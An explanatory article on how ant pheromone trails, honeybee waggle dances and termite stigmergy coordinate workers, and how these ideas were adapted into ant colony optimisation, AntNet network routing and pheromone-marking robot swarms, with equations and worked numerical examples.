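# Ant trails and bee dances as models for coordinating artificial agents

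## How insect colonies direct workers, and the allocation problem in engineered systems

Ant and honeybee colonies divide thousands of workers among food sources, building work and other tasks without any member assigning them. Many ants do this with chemical trails on the ground, and honeybees use a dance on the comb that signals the location of food or a possible nest site. Since about 1990, computer scientists and roboticists have turned both mechanisms into algorithms for network traffic, servers, robots and, most recently, language models that use software tools.

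Insect colonies and computer systems both have to allocate many workers as demand changes, when nobody sees the whole system. Kolay, Boulay and d'Ettorre (2020) point out in *Regulation of Ant Foraging* that an ant in a large colony has only local information, which depends on its position in the nest and on the nestmates around it. A forager may therefore have no direct knowledge of how much food the colony needs. A server in a large data centre is in much the same position if it can read only its own queue.

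Taxis in a city without a dispatcher are a familiar example of the allocation problem. Each driver is an agent, which means anything that senses, decides and acts by itself, whether an insect, a robot, a server process or a language model with tools. Allocation is the division of agents among tasks, places or resources, such as the split of cabs between the airport and the railway station. Recruitment is a signal by which one agent brings others to a task or place it has found, as when a driver comes upon a theatre crowd and radios two colleagues. If those two also radio colleagues, the calls multiply. This is positive feedback, in which more of something causes still more of it. Eventually the line of empty cabs grows so long that drivers stay away, which is negative feedback because it damps growth. Positive feedback lets the discovery help more than one driver, and negative feedback keeps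 every cab in the city from ending up outside the theatre.

### Ant trails

When a single ant finds a large piece of food near its nest, it signals as it walks home. The longhorn crazy ant, *Paratrechina longicornis*, makes this walk in fits and starts. *A locally-blazed ant trail achieves efficient collective navigation despite limited information* used a side-view camera to show that the ant touches the tip of its abdomen to the ground when it slows. Chemical analysis of those spots found undecane, a light hydrocarbon that evaporates fast. A chemical that ants lay on the ground and nestmates follow is called a trail pheromone.

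Nestmates detect the pheromone with their antennae. *Comparative Quantification of Trail-Following Behavior in Pest Ants* describes how they weave along the trail, drifting out of the vapour on one side and then the other. Ants that reach the food add their own marks on the way back, and the stronger trail draws more ants until a column forms. Equations fitted to the behaviour of ants at a forked bridge relate the strength of the marks to the share of ants that take each branch.

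Several things keep the column from drawing in the whole workforce. Evaporation removes marks that no ant renews. According to *Electrically Stimulated Fire Ants*, fire ants reinforce the trail less and less as the food runs down, until food and trail both disappear. Kolay and colleagues list some ways that ants also limit traffic themselves. Black garden ants lay less pheromone on a trail that already carries a lot of it, and less when they keep colliding with other ants, while Pharaoh's ants put a repellent "no-entry" chemical on unrewarding paths.

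Generalizing about "the ant" as a model calls for caution, because more than 16,000 species have been named and biologists have studied recruitment in detail in only a handful. Some of those lay no mass-recruiting trail. In tandem running, for example, one ant leads one nestmate to the food, staying in touch by contact or short-range scent, so the number of recruits rises roughly in step with the number of successful scouts. Trails may also be unreliable signals of food quality. In several species ants mark more heavily for better food, but Kolay and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that the trail is a rather inaccurate guide to quality.

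### The waggle dance

The honeybee's signal carries more detail. A forager that has found good food returns to the dark hive and dances on the vertical surface of the comb. In the waggle run, she moves forward in a nearly straight line while swinging her body from side to side about 13 times a second. She then circles back to the start without waggling and repeats the run, alternating between clockwise and anticlockwise returns, so that her path resembles a figure eight. The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch discovered what the parts of the dance mean, and *Automatic detection and decoding of honey bee waggle dances* (Wario, Wild and colleagues, 2017) describes the code as three measurements.

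The angle of the waggle run indicates which direction to fly. Straight up on the comb represents the sun's compass direction, so a run 90° clockwise from vertical means flying 90° to the right of the sun. Successive runs splay to alternate sides, so anyone decoding a dance averages the angle over an even number of runs.

The duration of the waggle run indicates distance. Over a limited range, the two are roughly proportional. For example, if bees trained to a feeder 400 metres away waggle for half a second, a one-second run indicates about 800 metres. (These figures are invented; the true conversion varies from place to place.) A bee judges how far she has flown by how much scenery moves past her eyes, so headwinds, trees and buildings alter her estimate, and observers have to calibrate the scale with feeders at known distances.

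A bee back from a rich source hurries through the return run of her dance, so the dance's tempo indicates the source's worth. Wario and colleagues treat that worth as proportional to *w*/*r*, where *w* is the average duration of the waggle run and *r* that of the return run. If two dancers advertise sites at the same distance with one-second waggle runs, and one returns in 1.5 seconds and the other in 3, the ratios are 0.67 and 0.33. The faster dancer also fits in 24 runs a minute to the other's 15, which gives bystanders more chances to pick up her signal. Ai, Okada and colleagues (2019) report in *Neuroethology of the Waggle Dance* that dances for richer food also contain more waggle runs in total.

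The waggle dance is regular enough for software to decode. Wario and colleagues filmed a colony of 2,000 bees with cheap webcams, and their software found 89.8% of the waggle runs, though about one in twenty of its detections was false. Its angle readings were off by 2.9° on average, with a spread of about 7°, which is within the range of human error. The bees are less exact than the software, as individual runs within one dance scatter by 10° to 15° around the dancer's average. At a distance of one kilometre, that is roughly 175 to 260 metres sideways.

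The followers cannot see the dancer. Most of them stand at her side with their antennae against her body. Ai and colleagues report that the rhythm in which her waggling knocks the antennae depends on where the follower stands, which may be how a follower works out the dancer's heading. Her wings also beat in pulses, and organs in the followers' antennae respond to the moving air. Separate rules govern which bees follow a dance, how long they follow it, and whether they then act on it. A recruit that finds the food may come home and dance too, which creates positive feedback like that on the ant trail.

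### Stigmergy

Stigmergy, the usual name for what ants do with trails, comes from work on termites. *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, by Theraulaz and Bonabeau, describes two incompatible accounts of insect societies that biologists held up to the 1950s. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler treated the colony as an organism with laws of its own. The French biologist Etienne Rabaud held that each insect works as if it were alone and that the common nest is only the sum of their separate efforts. Neither account explained how insects that seem to ignore one another build a single orderly nest.

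In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé explained how termites coordinate their work, based on watching them rebuild a nest. Each change to the structure prompts a further change, by the same termite or another, so the builders do not need to attend to one another. He called this stigmergy, from Greek words for a sting or sign and for work. *Ant algorithms and stigmergy* (Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz, 2000) gives his definition in English as "stimulation of workers by the performance they have achieved".

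Termites build in two phases. At first they drop pellets of soil more or less at random. Once a heap reaches a critical size, it attracts more pellets, grows faster, and becomes a pillar. The standard explanation is that the pellets contain a pheromone, so a bigger heap smells stronger. Fading of the scent and competition between neighbouring pillars then limit the growth. Below a threshold number of builders, the scent fades between visits and no pillar starts. Dorigo and colleagues warn of the same failure in software, where a small population of artificial ants cannot renew its marks before they evaporate.

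Later work casts doubt on the chemical part of this account. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, call the experimental evidence for a "cement pheromone" weak. They gave groups of *Coptotermes gestroi* a disc of damp clay with two small pillars on it and loose pellets that carried no pheromone. The termites picked up pellets all over the disc but put them down at the tips of the pillars and along the disc's edge. The tips are both high and sharply curved, so to separate the two factors the experimenters replaced the pillars with a thin wall of constant height. In 7 of 11 trials the deposits gathered at the two ends of the wall's top edge, where curvature is greatest. Water evaporates quickly at the places the termites favoured, and they can probably sense this. Grassé studied a different species, and there is some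 evidence of a building pheromone from the queen in another termite, so chemistry may still play a part elsewhere. Grassé's principle holds either way, because the shape of the nest still guides where termites put the next pellet.

The dispute depends on a distinction that engineers also need. An agent can lay a mark whose only function is to signal, as an ant does with pheromone, or the state of the work can itself prompt more work. Parunak (2005), in *Expert Assessment of Human-Human Stigmergy*, calls the first marker-based and the second sematectonic. Footpaths show both. Walkers wear down the grass on a popular route and others follow the bare strip, which is sematectonic, while a signpost put up later is marker-based.

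The solitary wasp *Paralastor* is a clear example of how completed work can prompt the next step. It builds a mud funnel over its nest hole in five fixed stages, and the finished form of each stage triggers the next. In a 1978 experiment that Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe, Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The hole resembled the nest entrance where construction begins. The wasp inspected the damage several times, then built a second funnel on top of the first. A builder that responds only to the current state of the structure will repeat work whenever a late stage looks like an early one.

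In software, the distinction depends on which variable the agents read. Dorigo and colleagues separate programs in which the mark is an extra number, used only to guide later choices, from programs in which it is part of the problem's own data. An error in either misleads the next agent, but an error in the data also changes the solution.

Grassé's idea stayed within a small circle of insect specialists until about 1990, according to *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016). One of them, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, also belonged to a Brussels group that studied self-organisation in physics and chemistry, and from there the idea spread to computing. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, has since given it its most general form, in which an action leaves a trace in a medium and the trace stimulates a further action. The abstract of *Stigmergy as a Universal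 Coordination Mechanism* (Heylighen, 2015) lists five components (action, agent, medium, trace and coordination). *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (Paredes García, 2026) credits him with a shorter version with four components: an agent, a medium, a trace, and a stimulation rule that links the trace to what agents do next. On an ant trail, these are the ant, the ground, the pheromone and the tendency to follow stronger marks. On Wikipedia, they are the editor, the page, the edit and the urge to fix what looks wrong.

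The four-part version leaves out time, which is where engineered media differ most from the ground that ants mark. Paredes García (2026), in *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems*, writes one step of such a system as *m*′ = *D*(*U*(*m*, *a*)), where *m* is the present state of the medium, *a* is an action, *U* is the change the action makes, and *D* is the fading that follows. *D* weakens every pheromone mark, but it usually does nothing to a file or a database, so an old trace there keeps prompting action until somebody deletes it or writes an expiry rule.

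A trail is stigmergy by any of these definitions. A waggle dance is a direct signal from one animal to another: the dancer leaves no mark on the comb, and her followers must be beside her while she dances. Heylighen, in *Stigmergy*, makes the same distinction between traces, which let agents coordinate without being present at the same time, and the real-time alignment of birds in a flock. Writers on artificial swarms often blur this distinction. Correia, Sebastião and Santana (2017), in *On the Role of Stigmergy in Cognition*, separate direct interaction from stigmergy and say that a model based on bee dances does not involve stigmergy, yet they discuss ants and bees side by side as examples of swarm cognition. The grouping is reasonable as far as feedback goes, since both signals amplify a discovery. But a designer who uses trails must provide a shared medium and some way of clearing old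 marks, while one who uses dances must provide a channel to agents that are free to listen at that moment.

### Schedulers, auctions and the test of a copy

Engineers usually allocate agents with a central scheduler or an auction instead. A central scheduler collects the state of every worker and task and issues assignments, like a taxi dispatcher with a map of all the cabs. It can consider the whole situation at once, but it depends on fresh reports, and work stalls if it fails without a backup. In an auction, each agent responds to an announced task with a bid that states its suitability or the resources it would need, and the best bid wins, as when drivers answer a call with their arrival times. No agent needs information about the whole system, but every task requires a round of messages, and a poor estimate can win. Parunak argues that central control is not feasible in large distributed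 systems made of components with limited resources. Data centres with thousands of machines do run central schedulers, so the argument applies better to small robots or scattered sensors than to computing in general. Parunak also counts market prices as a kind of stigmergic marker, which makes some auctions more like ant trails than their name suggests.

Three questions therefore apply to any insect-inspired algorithm: what did the designers copy, what did they change, and what did they test the result against? Ant System, the first program to apply trail-following to a problem of this mathematical kind, looks for the shortest closed tour through a set of cities, a task known as the travelling salesman problem. The designers copied the trail as a stored number on each link between cities, an artificial pheromone that grows with use and fades with time. They changed a good deal about the ants.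 Each artificial ant keeps a record of the cities it has visited, takes the distance to the next one into account, and lays pheromone only after completing a tour, with more for a shorter tour. Some later versions also let a central routine add pheromone to the best tour found so far, which no single ant could do. Dorigo and colleagues report that on relatively small problems Ant System compared well with other general-purpose search methods, including simulated annealing and tabu search, but fell short of the best results then known for the travelling salesman problem.

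## How ant trails divide foragers between food sources

A trail lasts only as long as enough ants that have fed keep renewing it, so two trails from one nest compete for the same foragers. How the foragers divide between them depends largely on what each ant does where the trails fork.

### The choice at a fork

Deneubourg and his colleagues put that choice into an equation in 1990, and biologists still use it. If one branch carries an amount A of pheromone and the other an amount B, the probability that an ant takes the first is

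P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ]

The constant k is the attractiveness of a branch with no pheromone on it. When k is large, ants need to lay a lot of pheromone before it affects which branch other ants choose. The exponent n sets how sharply ants respond to a difference in pheromone between the branches. *The Trail Less Traveled* (Lanan, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2012) cites measured values of k = 20 and n = 2 for the Argentine ant, and k = 6 and n = 2 for the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*.

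Suppose that k = 20, A = 30 and B = 10. With n = 1, the ant takes the first branch with probability 50/80, or 0.625. With n = 2, the probability is 2,500/3,400, or about 0.74. The steeper response favours the stronger trail more, but still not enough to increase its share of the pheromone. The first branch holds 75% of the pheromone, but it attracts fewer than 75% of the ants and so gets fewer than 75% of the new marks.

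If the same branches carry ten times as much pheromone, 300 and 100 units, the probability of choosing the leading branch with n = 1 rises only to 0.73. This is still below the branch's 75% share of the pheromone, so its lead shrinks again. With n = 2, the probability rises to 0.88. The leading branch then gets 88% of the new marks, so its share grows and the next ants favour it even more strongly. This is symmetry breaking, in which a group settles on one of several equal options after a small chance difference is amplified.

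The tipping point is easy to find if traffic is steady, all ants leave the same amount, and new marks balance evaporation, so that the total across the two branches stays constant. For n = 2, an even split is stable as long as the total is no more than 2k. Above that, the trails settle where A × B = k². With k = 20, the threshold is 40 units, and a total of 100 units settles at about 96 on one branch and 4 on the other. With n = 1 and any k above zero, the trails always return to an even split.

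A colony needs enough traffic before it can settle on one trail. In *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié (2012) report that, in both models and experiments, ants split about evenly between two equal paths when few leave the nest, but most take the same path once the flow rises past a critical level.

Lanan and colleagues varied k and n in simulations of up to 2,000 ants with four identical food sources, so an even split would put 25% of the ants at each. With k = 0 and n = 1, the busiest source drew about 28% of the ants in the median run. With n = 2 it drew 70%, and with n = 3 it drew 88%. But with k = 20 and n = 2, the values measured in Argentine ants, it drew 27%. Each fed ant in the model added only 0.02 units to a trail, so a k of 20 outweighed the pheromone. A programmer who takes k from a biology paper but uses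 different pheromone units may get a colony that hardly responds to its own trails.

Ants can keep several trails going at once when their response to pheromone is less steep. *Walk this way* (Hartman, Ryan and Karamched, 2024) models 1,000 ants hopping about a grid, where the weight an ant gives to a neighbouring square rises linearly with the extra pheromone there. The ants form trails to more than one food source at the same time.

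The exponent n = 2 summarises how a stream of ants divides at a fork, but individual ants may respond less steeply to pheromone. For *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* (2012), Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues filmed ants exploring an empty arena and estimated the pheromone at each point from the number of ants that had already passed it. An ant turned towards the side with more pheromone, by an angle proportional to the difference between the two sides divided by their sum. This is a proportional response, like n = 1. But when they added random error to each ant's direction, their calculations produced a steep curve much like Deneubourg's.

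### Bridges with two branches

Deneubourg's equation came from experiments in which a colony had to cross a bridge with two branches to reach food. When the branches were equal, Argentine ants used both in similar numbers at first and later concentrated on one. Black garden ants did much the same on a diamond-shaped bridge. In the 15 trials that Jeanson and colleagues report, foragers mostly used a single branch.

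The test requires equal branches, as Jeanson and colleagues show with a simulation of 26 cockroaches and two shelters. When one shelter was ten times as attractive as the other, most of the cockroaches ended up there whether or not they responded to one another, so an observer could have mistaken individual preferences for a group decision. When the shelters were identical, the cockroaches gathered in one of them only if each was much less likely to leave a crowded shelter.

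When two branches differ in length, colonies usually settle on the shorter one. The usual explanation is that ants that happen to take the short branch get back sooner, so it has return marks on it while the first ants on the long branch are still walking. Positive feedback then amplifies this early lead. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) compared this explanation with others in black garden ants, which chose the shorter path by a large majority. Laying trail in both directions contributed much less than U-turns, in which an ant gives up on a branch partway and goes back. An algorithm that gives short routes a head start in marking may therefore leave out U-turns, the behaviour that matters most in this species.

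Colonies are much worse at choosing the short branch when it is added late. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) first gave ants only a long path and later opened a shorter one. Most of the ants stayed on the long path. In the choice function with k = 20 and n = 2, if the old branch carries 100 units of pheromone and the new one none, about 97 ants in 100 take the old branch. Evaporation does little to help the new branch, because those 97 ants keep renewing the old trail.

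Food sources can trap a colony in the same way. In another experiment, published in 1990, Beckers and three colleagues let black garden ants establish themselves at a feeder with poor food, then offered one with better food. The colonies could not switch. *How to not get stuck* points out that the search algorithms descended from Ant System can have the same problem, settling on a mediocre solution before they find a good one.

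Some species can leave an established trail for a better one. The big-headed ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, uses a long-lasting pheromone while exploring and a short-lived one after finding food. Jeanson and colleagues report that most of its foragers moved to a short path that experimenters opened late. Mistakes can also help, since an ant that loses the trail may find a better food source.

Colonies offered two equal feeders do not always settle on one. I'Anson Price, Grüter and colleagues (2016), in *Symmetry breaking in mass-recruiting ants*, tested 20 colonies of Pharaoh's ants, each with about 600 workers. A clear preference emerged in 7 of the 20 trials with two weak sugar solutions (0.1 molar), 9 with two medium ones (0.5 molar) and only 4 with two strong ones (1 molar). The low count for strong solutions is hard to reconcile with the choice function, because richer food should lead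 to more pheromone and a more uneven split. I'Anson Price and colleagues suggest that ants respond to the ratio between trail strengths. Where food is poor and few ants leave pheromone, one ant's deposit can change the ratio a lot. Where food is rich, both trails are strong and a single deposit makes little difference.

The same colonies could still tell better food from worse. Given a choice between a strong and a weak solution, they favoured the strong one in 12 trials, the weak one in 1, and neither in 7.

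### Crowding at the feeder

Laboratory feeders usually have room for every ant that arrives, but wild food sources often don't. Aphids, for example, release only so much honeydew, the sugary liquid that many ants live on. In *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012) asked whether limited room might keep a colony from getting stuck on one food source.

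The experimenters used six colonies of black garden ants, with 2,400 to 4,700 workers each, and withheld food for four days before each trial. The ants walked up a T-shaped track to two dishes of identical sugar syrup, about 30 centimetres apart. Each dish had 1, 3, 9 or 27 small holes in its base, and up to eight ants could drink at a hole. They covered the track with fresh paper for each trial so that no old pheromone remained.

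When both dishes had one hole, the colonies used them evenly. The dish that was ahead after five minutes got an average of 51% of the feeding ants over the two-hour trial. This share rose to 59% with 3 holes, 62% with 9 and 63% with 27. In 11 of the 12 trials with 9 or 27 holes, the early leader was also the busier dish overall, so an early lead mattered a great deal when there was plenty of room. The choice function can produce a much more uneven split than 63 to 37, with nearly all the ants at one dish.

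In their second experiment, Grüter and colleagues gave each colony one dish, then added a second after 15 minutes. The second dish held the same syrup but had three times as many holes. When the first dish had 1 hole and the second had 3, most foragers moved to the second within 10 minutes on average. When the first had 9 holes and the second had 27, most stayed at the first for the rest of the 90-minute trial. The result for 3 and 9 holes fell in between.

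Ants that could not reach the syrup because of crowding left empty, and more did so when the dish had only one hole. In the trials with two one-hole dishes, empty ants were about 3.2 times as likely as full ones to walk towards the other dish instead of heading home. There they could feed and lay a trail of their own. Crowding therefore acted as negative feedback, strongest at the dish that had attracted too many ants, and it divided the foragers without any ant having to compare the dishes.

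Grüter and colleagues then built a simulation with 500 ants to see whether this was enough. A patch of food had room for 8, 24, 72 or 216 ants, to match the different numbers of holes. An ant that found room fed for a minute and marked its way home, while one that found the patch full ignored the trail and wandered off at random. As in the experiment, a second patch with three times the room opened after 15 minutes.

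With room for 8 ants at the first patch and 24 at the second, the simulated colony switched quickly to the second patch. On average, the second patch had more ants than the first after 1,115 seconds, but its branch did not have more pheromone than the first patch's branch until 1,374 seconds, more than four minutes later. The change in pheromone therefore could not have started the move.

The colony could switch to the new food even when Grüter and colleagues set evaporation on the first branch to zero. However strong that trail became, the patch had space for only eight ants, so the surplus ants went elsewhere and some of them found the new food. Faster evaporation did shorten the time to the switch.

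At the model's normal rate of evaporation, a trail can lose most of its strength long before it disappears. Pheromone on each square faded by 0.4% a second, leaving a fraction 0.996ᵗ after t seconds, so half was gone after ln 0.5 / ln 0.996, or about 173 seconds. Grüter and colleagues chose this rate so that ants could detect a trail for about 45 minutes, in line with measurements on the real species. Trails lasted this long because each returning ant left 60 units on every square it crossed, while ants could detect as little as 0.05. A busy trail could halve about 15 times before the ants lost it.

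At the model's evaporation rate, a trail that no ant renewed would lose 91% of its pheromone in 10 minutes and still be detectable. This weakens Grüter and colleagues' argument that evaporation is unlikely to explain the switch in real colonies because the switch took only about 10 minutes and this species' trails last at least 40 to 60. The simulations without evaporation support that conclusion much better.

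They also show that crowding makes a colony switch patches only if the colony is large enough and the patches are close enough together. With fewer than 150 foragers, too few ants found the smaller patch full to cause a switch. With room for 72 ants at the first patch and 216 at the second, the colony needed more than about 2,000 foragers to switch. When the patches were about two metres apart, a colony of 500 no longer switched, because ants that left the first patch rarely came across the second.

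When Lanan and colleagues limited each food source in their simulations to 15 ants, large colonies spread out more evenly under every choice rule they tried. Real ants may also avoid feeding beside nestmates. *Negative feedback* describes an experiment in which black garden ants were trained to visit two equally good food sources with different odours. Each ant fed alone at one source and beside nestmates, or beads coated to smell like them, at the other. The ants tended to avoid the food where nestmates had been present and laid less pheromone on the way to it.

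### Route memory and closed circles

The choice function ignores ants' memories of earlier trips, but real foragers make the same trip many times and remember it. *Combining social and private information* (Freas, Buehlmann and Spetch, 2026) describes an experiment on *Paraponera clavata*, a giant tropical ant. Researchers put a Y-shaped maze on a trail, with sugar water at the end of one arm and plain water at the end of the other. Returning ants marked the paper floor of the sugar arm with pheromone. The researchers then switched the papers so that the pheromone led to the plain water. Most inexperienced ants followed it, while most experienced ants went to the arm where they had found sugar before.

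Black garden ants rely more on pheromone trails and less on memory in dim light, when landmarks are hard to see. They are also more likely to follow a trail that conflicts with their memory if they have just met a nestmate carrying richer food than they are used to.

Memory may have trapped the colonies in the classic feeder experiment. Czaczkes, Salmane and colleagues (2016), in *Private information alone can trigger trapping of ant colonies*, separated the effects of memory and pheromone and found that memory alone was enough to keep ants at the poorer of two food sources. It did not keep them on the longer of two paths, probably because their memories of the route were not detailed enough. Ants may therefore get stuck at a poor feeder and on a long path for different reasons. Faster pheromone evaporation could free ants from an old trail but would not affect their memory of a food source.

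Memory could also explain the behavior attributed to the "no-entry" pheromone of Pharaoh's ants. Freas and colleagues report that later attempts to reproduce the pheromone's effect at trail forks failed, and that the ants may abandon a branch mainly because they remember it as unrewarding.

Many army ant species are almost blind and rely almost entirely on pheromone trails. If part of a raiding column loses contact with the rest, the ants in front may come across the trail of those behind and follow it. The column then closes into a ring, called an ant mill, and the ants can circle until they die of exhaustion. As Freas and colleagues explain, a trail does not indicate which direction leads home, so the ants cannot tell from the pheromone that they are walking in a circle. Evaporation does not break the ring either, because army ants mark the ground as they walk, whether or not they have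 found food, so each lap renews the trail. If only fed ants laid pheromone, as Grüter and colleagues report for black garden ants, a ring with no food on it would fade.

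## Artificial pheromone in network routing and robot swarms

A computer program can avoid the army ants' closed circle by keeping a list of the places each artificial ant has visited. Ant colony optimisation, the family of search methods descended from Ant System, depends on such lists, and so does AntNet, which uses artificial ants to route data through a network. Small robots that mark a real floor usually keep no list and respond to whatever marks they meet. Their designers first have to find a surface that can hold a mark.

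### The rules of ant colony optimisation

The method works on any problem that a programmer can draw as points joined by links. Each link has two numbers: its artificial pheromone, τ, and a local estimate, η, of how good the link looks by itself. For the travelling salesman problem, η is usually 1 divided by the distance. An ant takes link j with probability

P(j) = τⱼᵃ ηⱼᵇ / Σ τᵢᵃ ηᵢᵇ

where the sum covers the links to all the cities that the ant has not yet visited. The exponents a and b set the weight of the pheromone and of the estimate. If b is zero, the estimate drops out and the formula becomes the choice function for real ants with k = 0.

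Suppose one link is 10 kilometres long and carries 2 units of pheromone, while another is 5 kilometres long and carries 1 unit. With a = 1 and b = 2, their weights are 2/100 and 1/25, or 0.02 and 0.04. The ant takes the shorter link two times in three, although that link has half the pheromone.

When every ant has completed a tour, the program updates each link:

τ ← (1 − ρ)τ + Σ Q/L

Here ρ is the share of pheromone that evaporates in each round, L is the length of a tour that used the link, and Q is a constant. With ρ = 0.5 and Q = 100, a tour of length 100 adds 1 unit to each of its links and a tour of length 200 adds half a unit. A link that starts with 2 units and belongs to both tours ends the round with 2.5. If neither tour used it, it ends with 1.

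In problems where an ant can revisit a point, the program may also remove loops from the route before marking it. If an ant goes from A to B, on to C, back to B and then to D, only the links from A to B and from B to D gain pheromone.

Real ants do very little of this. They mark the ground as they walk, including on detours. A forager may remember a route, as the *Paraponera* experiment showed, but nobody has found an ant that keeps an ordered list of junctions and edits it. No ant compares the length of its whole route with a nestmate's. Short routes help real ants because the ants return sooner. The program removes that advantage by waiting for every ant to finish, so it gives shorter routes a larger deposit instead.

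### AntNet: how it routes data

Ant System searches a map that stays the same, but in a communications network, a link that was fast a second ago may now have a long queue. Each router has a table that determines which neighbour should get a packet bound for a given destination, and most routing methods list a single best neighbour. *AntNet* (Di Caro and Dorigo, 2011; first published in 1998) instead gives each neighbour a probability, which serves as the pheromone. For one destination, a router with three neighbours might hold the values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

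Every 0.3 seconds, each router sends out a small packet called a forward ant. The router picks the ant's destination at random, with a higher chance of choosing destinations to which it sends more data. The ant waits in the same queues as ordinary data, so its travel time reflects the delays that data packets meet. It records each router it passes and when it got there.

To choose the next link, the ant combines the table with the length of the queues:

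P′ = (P + wl) / (1 + w(N − 1))

N is the number of neighbours, and l is 1 minus the link's share of all the data waiting at that router. The weight w worked well between 0.2 and 0.5. If the links with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the waiting data, l is 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With w = 0.3, the ant's probabilities of taking those links become about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. The busiest link is still the most likely choice, but by a much smaller margin.

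The ant avoids routers it has already visited if it can. If it must return to one, it erases the loop from its list. The program deletes any ant that has spent more than half its life in a loop, because it is useless as a guide to current delays.

At the destination, the forward ant passes its list to a backward ant, which retraces the route in reverse. Backward ants travel in a priority queue so that their information reaches routers quickly. At each router on the way back, the backward ant updates the probabilities for the destination it came from. If part of the trip was fast, it also updates the entries for routers along that part.

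Di Caro and Dorigo describe an earlier system for telephone networks, by Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, that stayed closer to real ants. Each ant laid artificial pheromone as it travelled instead of waiting until the end of its trip. This suited their model because a call occupied a path equally in both directions. In data networks, queues can be long in one direction and short in the other, so an AntNet ant has to complete the outward trip before its travel times can be used.

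### The reward and the update

A travel time of 100 milliseconds may be poor on a quiet network and excellent on a congested one. Each router therefore scores a trip against recent trips to the same destination. If T is the new time, B the best recent time and S an upper estimate of the average, the reward is

r = 0.7(B/T) + 0.3(S − B) / [(S − B) + (T − B)]

With B = 40 and S = 60 milliseconds, a trip of 50 milliseconds scores 0.76 and a trip of 100 milliseconds scores about 0.36. If congestion has raised the best recent time to 100 milliseconds, the same 100-millisecond trip scores 1.

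A last step widens the gap between the scores of good and bad trips by replacing r with s(r)/s(1), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(c/x)) and c depends on the number of neighbours. With c = 2, a score of 0.76 becomes 0.56, while a score of 0.36 falls to about 0.03. Slow trips still get a small score, so when a sudden surge in traffic slows every route, the router can distinguish routes by how often ants arrive.

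The router then adds r(1 − P) to the probability of the link that the ant used and subtracts rP from each of the others:

- used link: P ← P + r(1 − P)
- every other link: P ← P − rP

If the links start again at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is rewarded with r = 0.2, its value rises to 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44. The first falls to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40, and the third falls to 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16. The three values still add up to 1, and the second is now the highest.

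Real pheromone evaporates whether or not ants reinforce another trail. In AntNet, a link loses pheromone only when an ant returns through a different link, so a routing table that no ant reaches stays unchanged indefinitely.

The update is also why the size of the reward matters so much. Suppose there are two links with average rewards r₁ and r₂, and ants follow the table exactly. The first link's probability, P, rises by r₁(1 − P) when an ant uses that link and falls by r₂P when an ant uses the other. Its expected change is P(1 − P)(r₁ − r₂), which is zero if the rewards are equal. When Di Caro and Dorigo gave every trip the same reward, the algorithm still performed moderately well, which they attribute to ants on faster routes returning sooner, but it could not compete with the best routing methods.

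They also point out that AntNet resembles older routing schemes based on learning automata, simple units that become more likely to repeat actions that turn out well. This resemblance is relevant to the dispute over how much insect metaphors contribute to such algorithms.

Data packets also take links chosen at random using the same table, after an adjustment that makes very unlikely links even less likely to be chosen. Spreading traffic this way improved performance by as much as 30% to 40% in some tests.

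### How AntNet performed

Di Caro and Dorigo compared AntNet with six algorithms in simulation. One was a simplified version of OSPF, the standard protocol for routing inside large networks, with a fixed weight for each link. Two others, SPF and Bellman–Ford, recalculated shortest paths as delays changed. Q-routing and predictive Q-routing learned travel times from data passing through the network. The sixth, Daemon, could read every queue in the network at once, which no real router can do, so it served as a rough upper bound on performance.

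The smallest network had 8 nodes, and all the traffic ran between two of them. The load was more than one link could carry, so the algorithm had to split it over three paths. AntNet delivered nearly as much data as Daemon. Predictive Q-routing delivered about 15% less than AntNet, and the others delivered about 30% less.

On a 14-node model of NSFNET, a 1987 American research network, the results were closer. With traffic spread evenly, SPF and Bellman–Ford carried about 10% more data than AntNet, but their delays were about 50% worse. Delay here means the time within which 90% of delivered packets arrived. When four nodes handled unusually heavy traffic, SPF's delays were about 20% worse than AntNet's, and Daemon did about 50% better than AntNet.

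AntNet did best on the largest network, a 57-node model of a Japanese telephone company's backbone. Its delays were roughly a tenth of its competitors' and close to Daemon's. All the algorithms except OSPF carried about the same amount of data. On lightly loaded networks, the choice of algorithm made little difference.

The ants used less than 0.5% of the available bandwidth in every test. Sending them much more often clogged the network, and sending them too rarely left the routing tables out of date, but a wide range of intervals in between worked about equally well.

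These results are strong evidence that ant-like packets can find good routes in a busy network, but weaker evidence that AntNet would have beaten the routers of its day. Administrators set OSPF's link costs using what they know about traffic, but the simplified version's costs were set without that knowledge. No link or router failed in the simulations. The model also left out the software that puts packets back in order and resends lost ones.

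That last omission may matter for a method that sends packets of the same file along different paths. The packets can arrive out of order, and common internet software may treat this as packet loss and slow down. Whatever the main reason, ant-based routing has remained largely a research subject, and network operators still rely mainly on OSPF and a similar protocol, IS-IS, inside their networks.

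### Surfaces that can hold a mark

Routers store artificial pheromone in memory, but robots on a bare floor need another way to store it. *Phormica* (Salman, Garzón Ramos and colleagues, 2020) reviews the substitutes that roboticists have built.

The cheapest option is to keep the marks on the robots. The robots exchange short infrared messages, and each robot stores them, acting as a patch of marked ground. This requires no special floor, but the marks move with the robots, and a robot out of sight of its neighbours cannot read them. Salman and colleagues question whether this counts as stigmergy, since it requires other robots to be present.

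Other laboratories put radio tags in the floor, each storing a number that passing robots can read and change. But a robot can read only one tag at a time, so it has trouble telling which way a trail gets stronger. The Kilogrid, a floor of communication modules for very small robots, tracks the robots above it and keeps the pheromone map on a computer.

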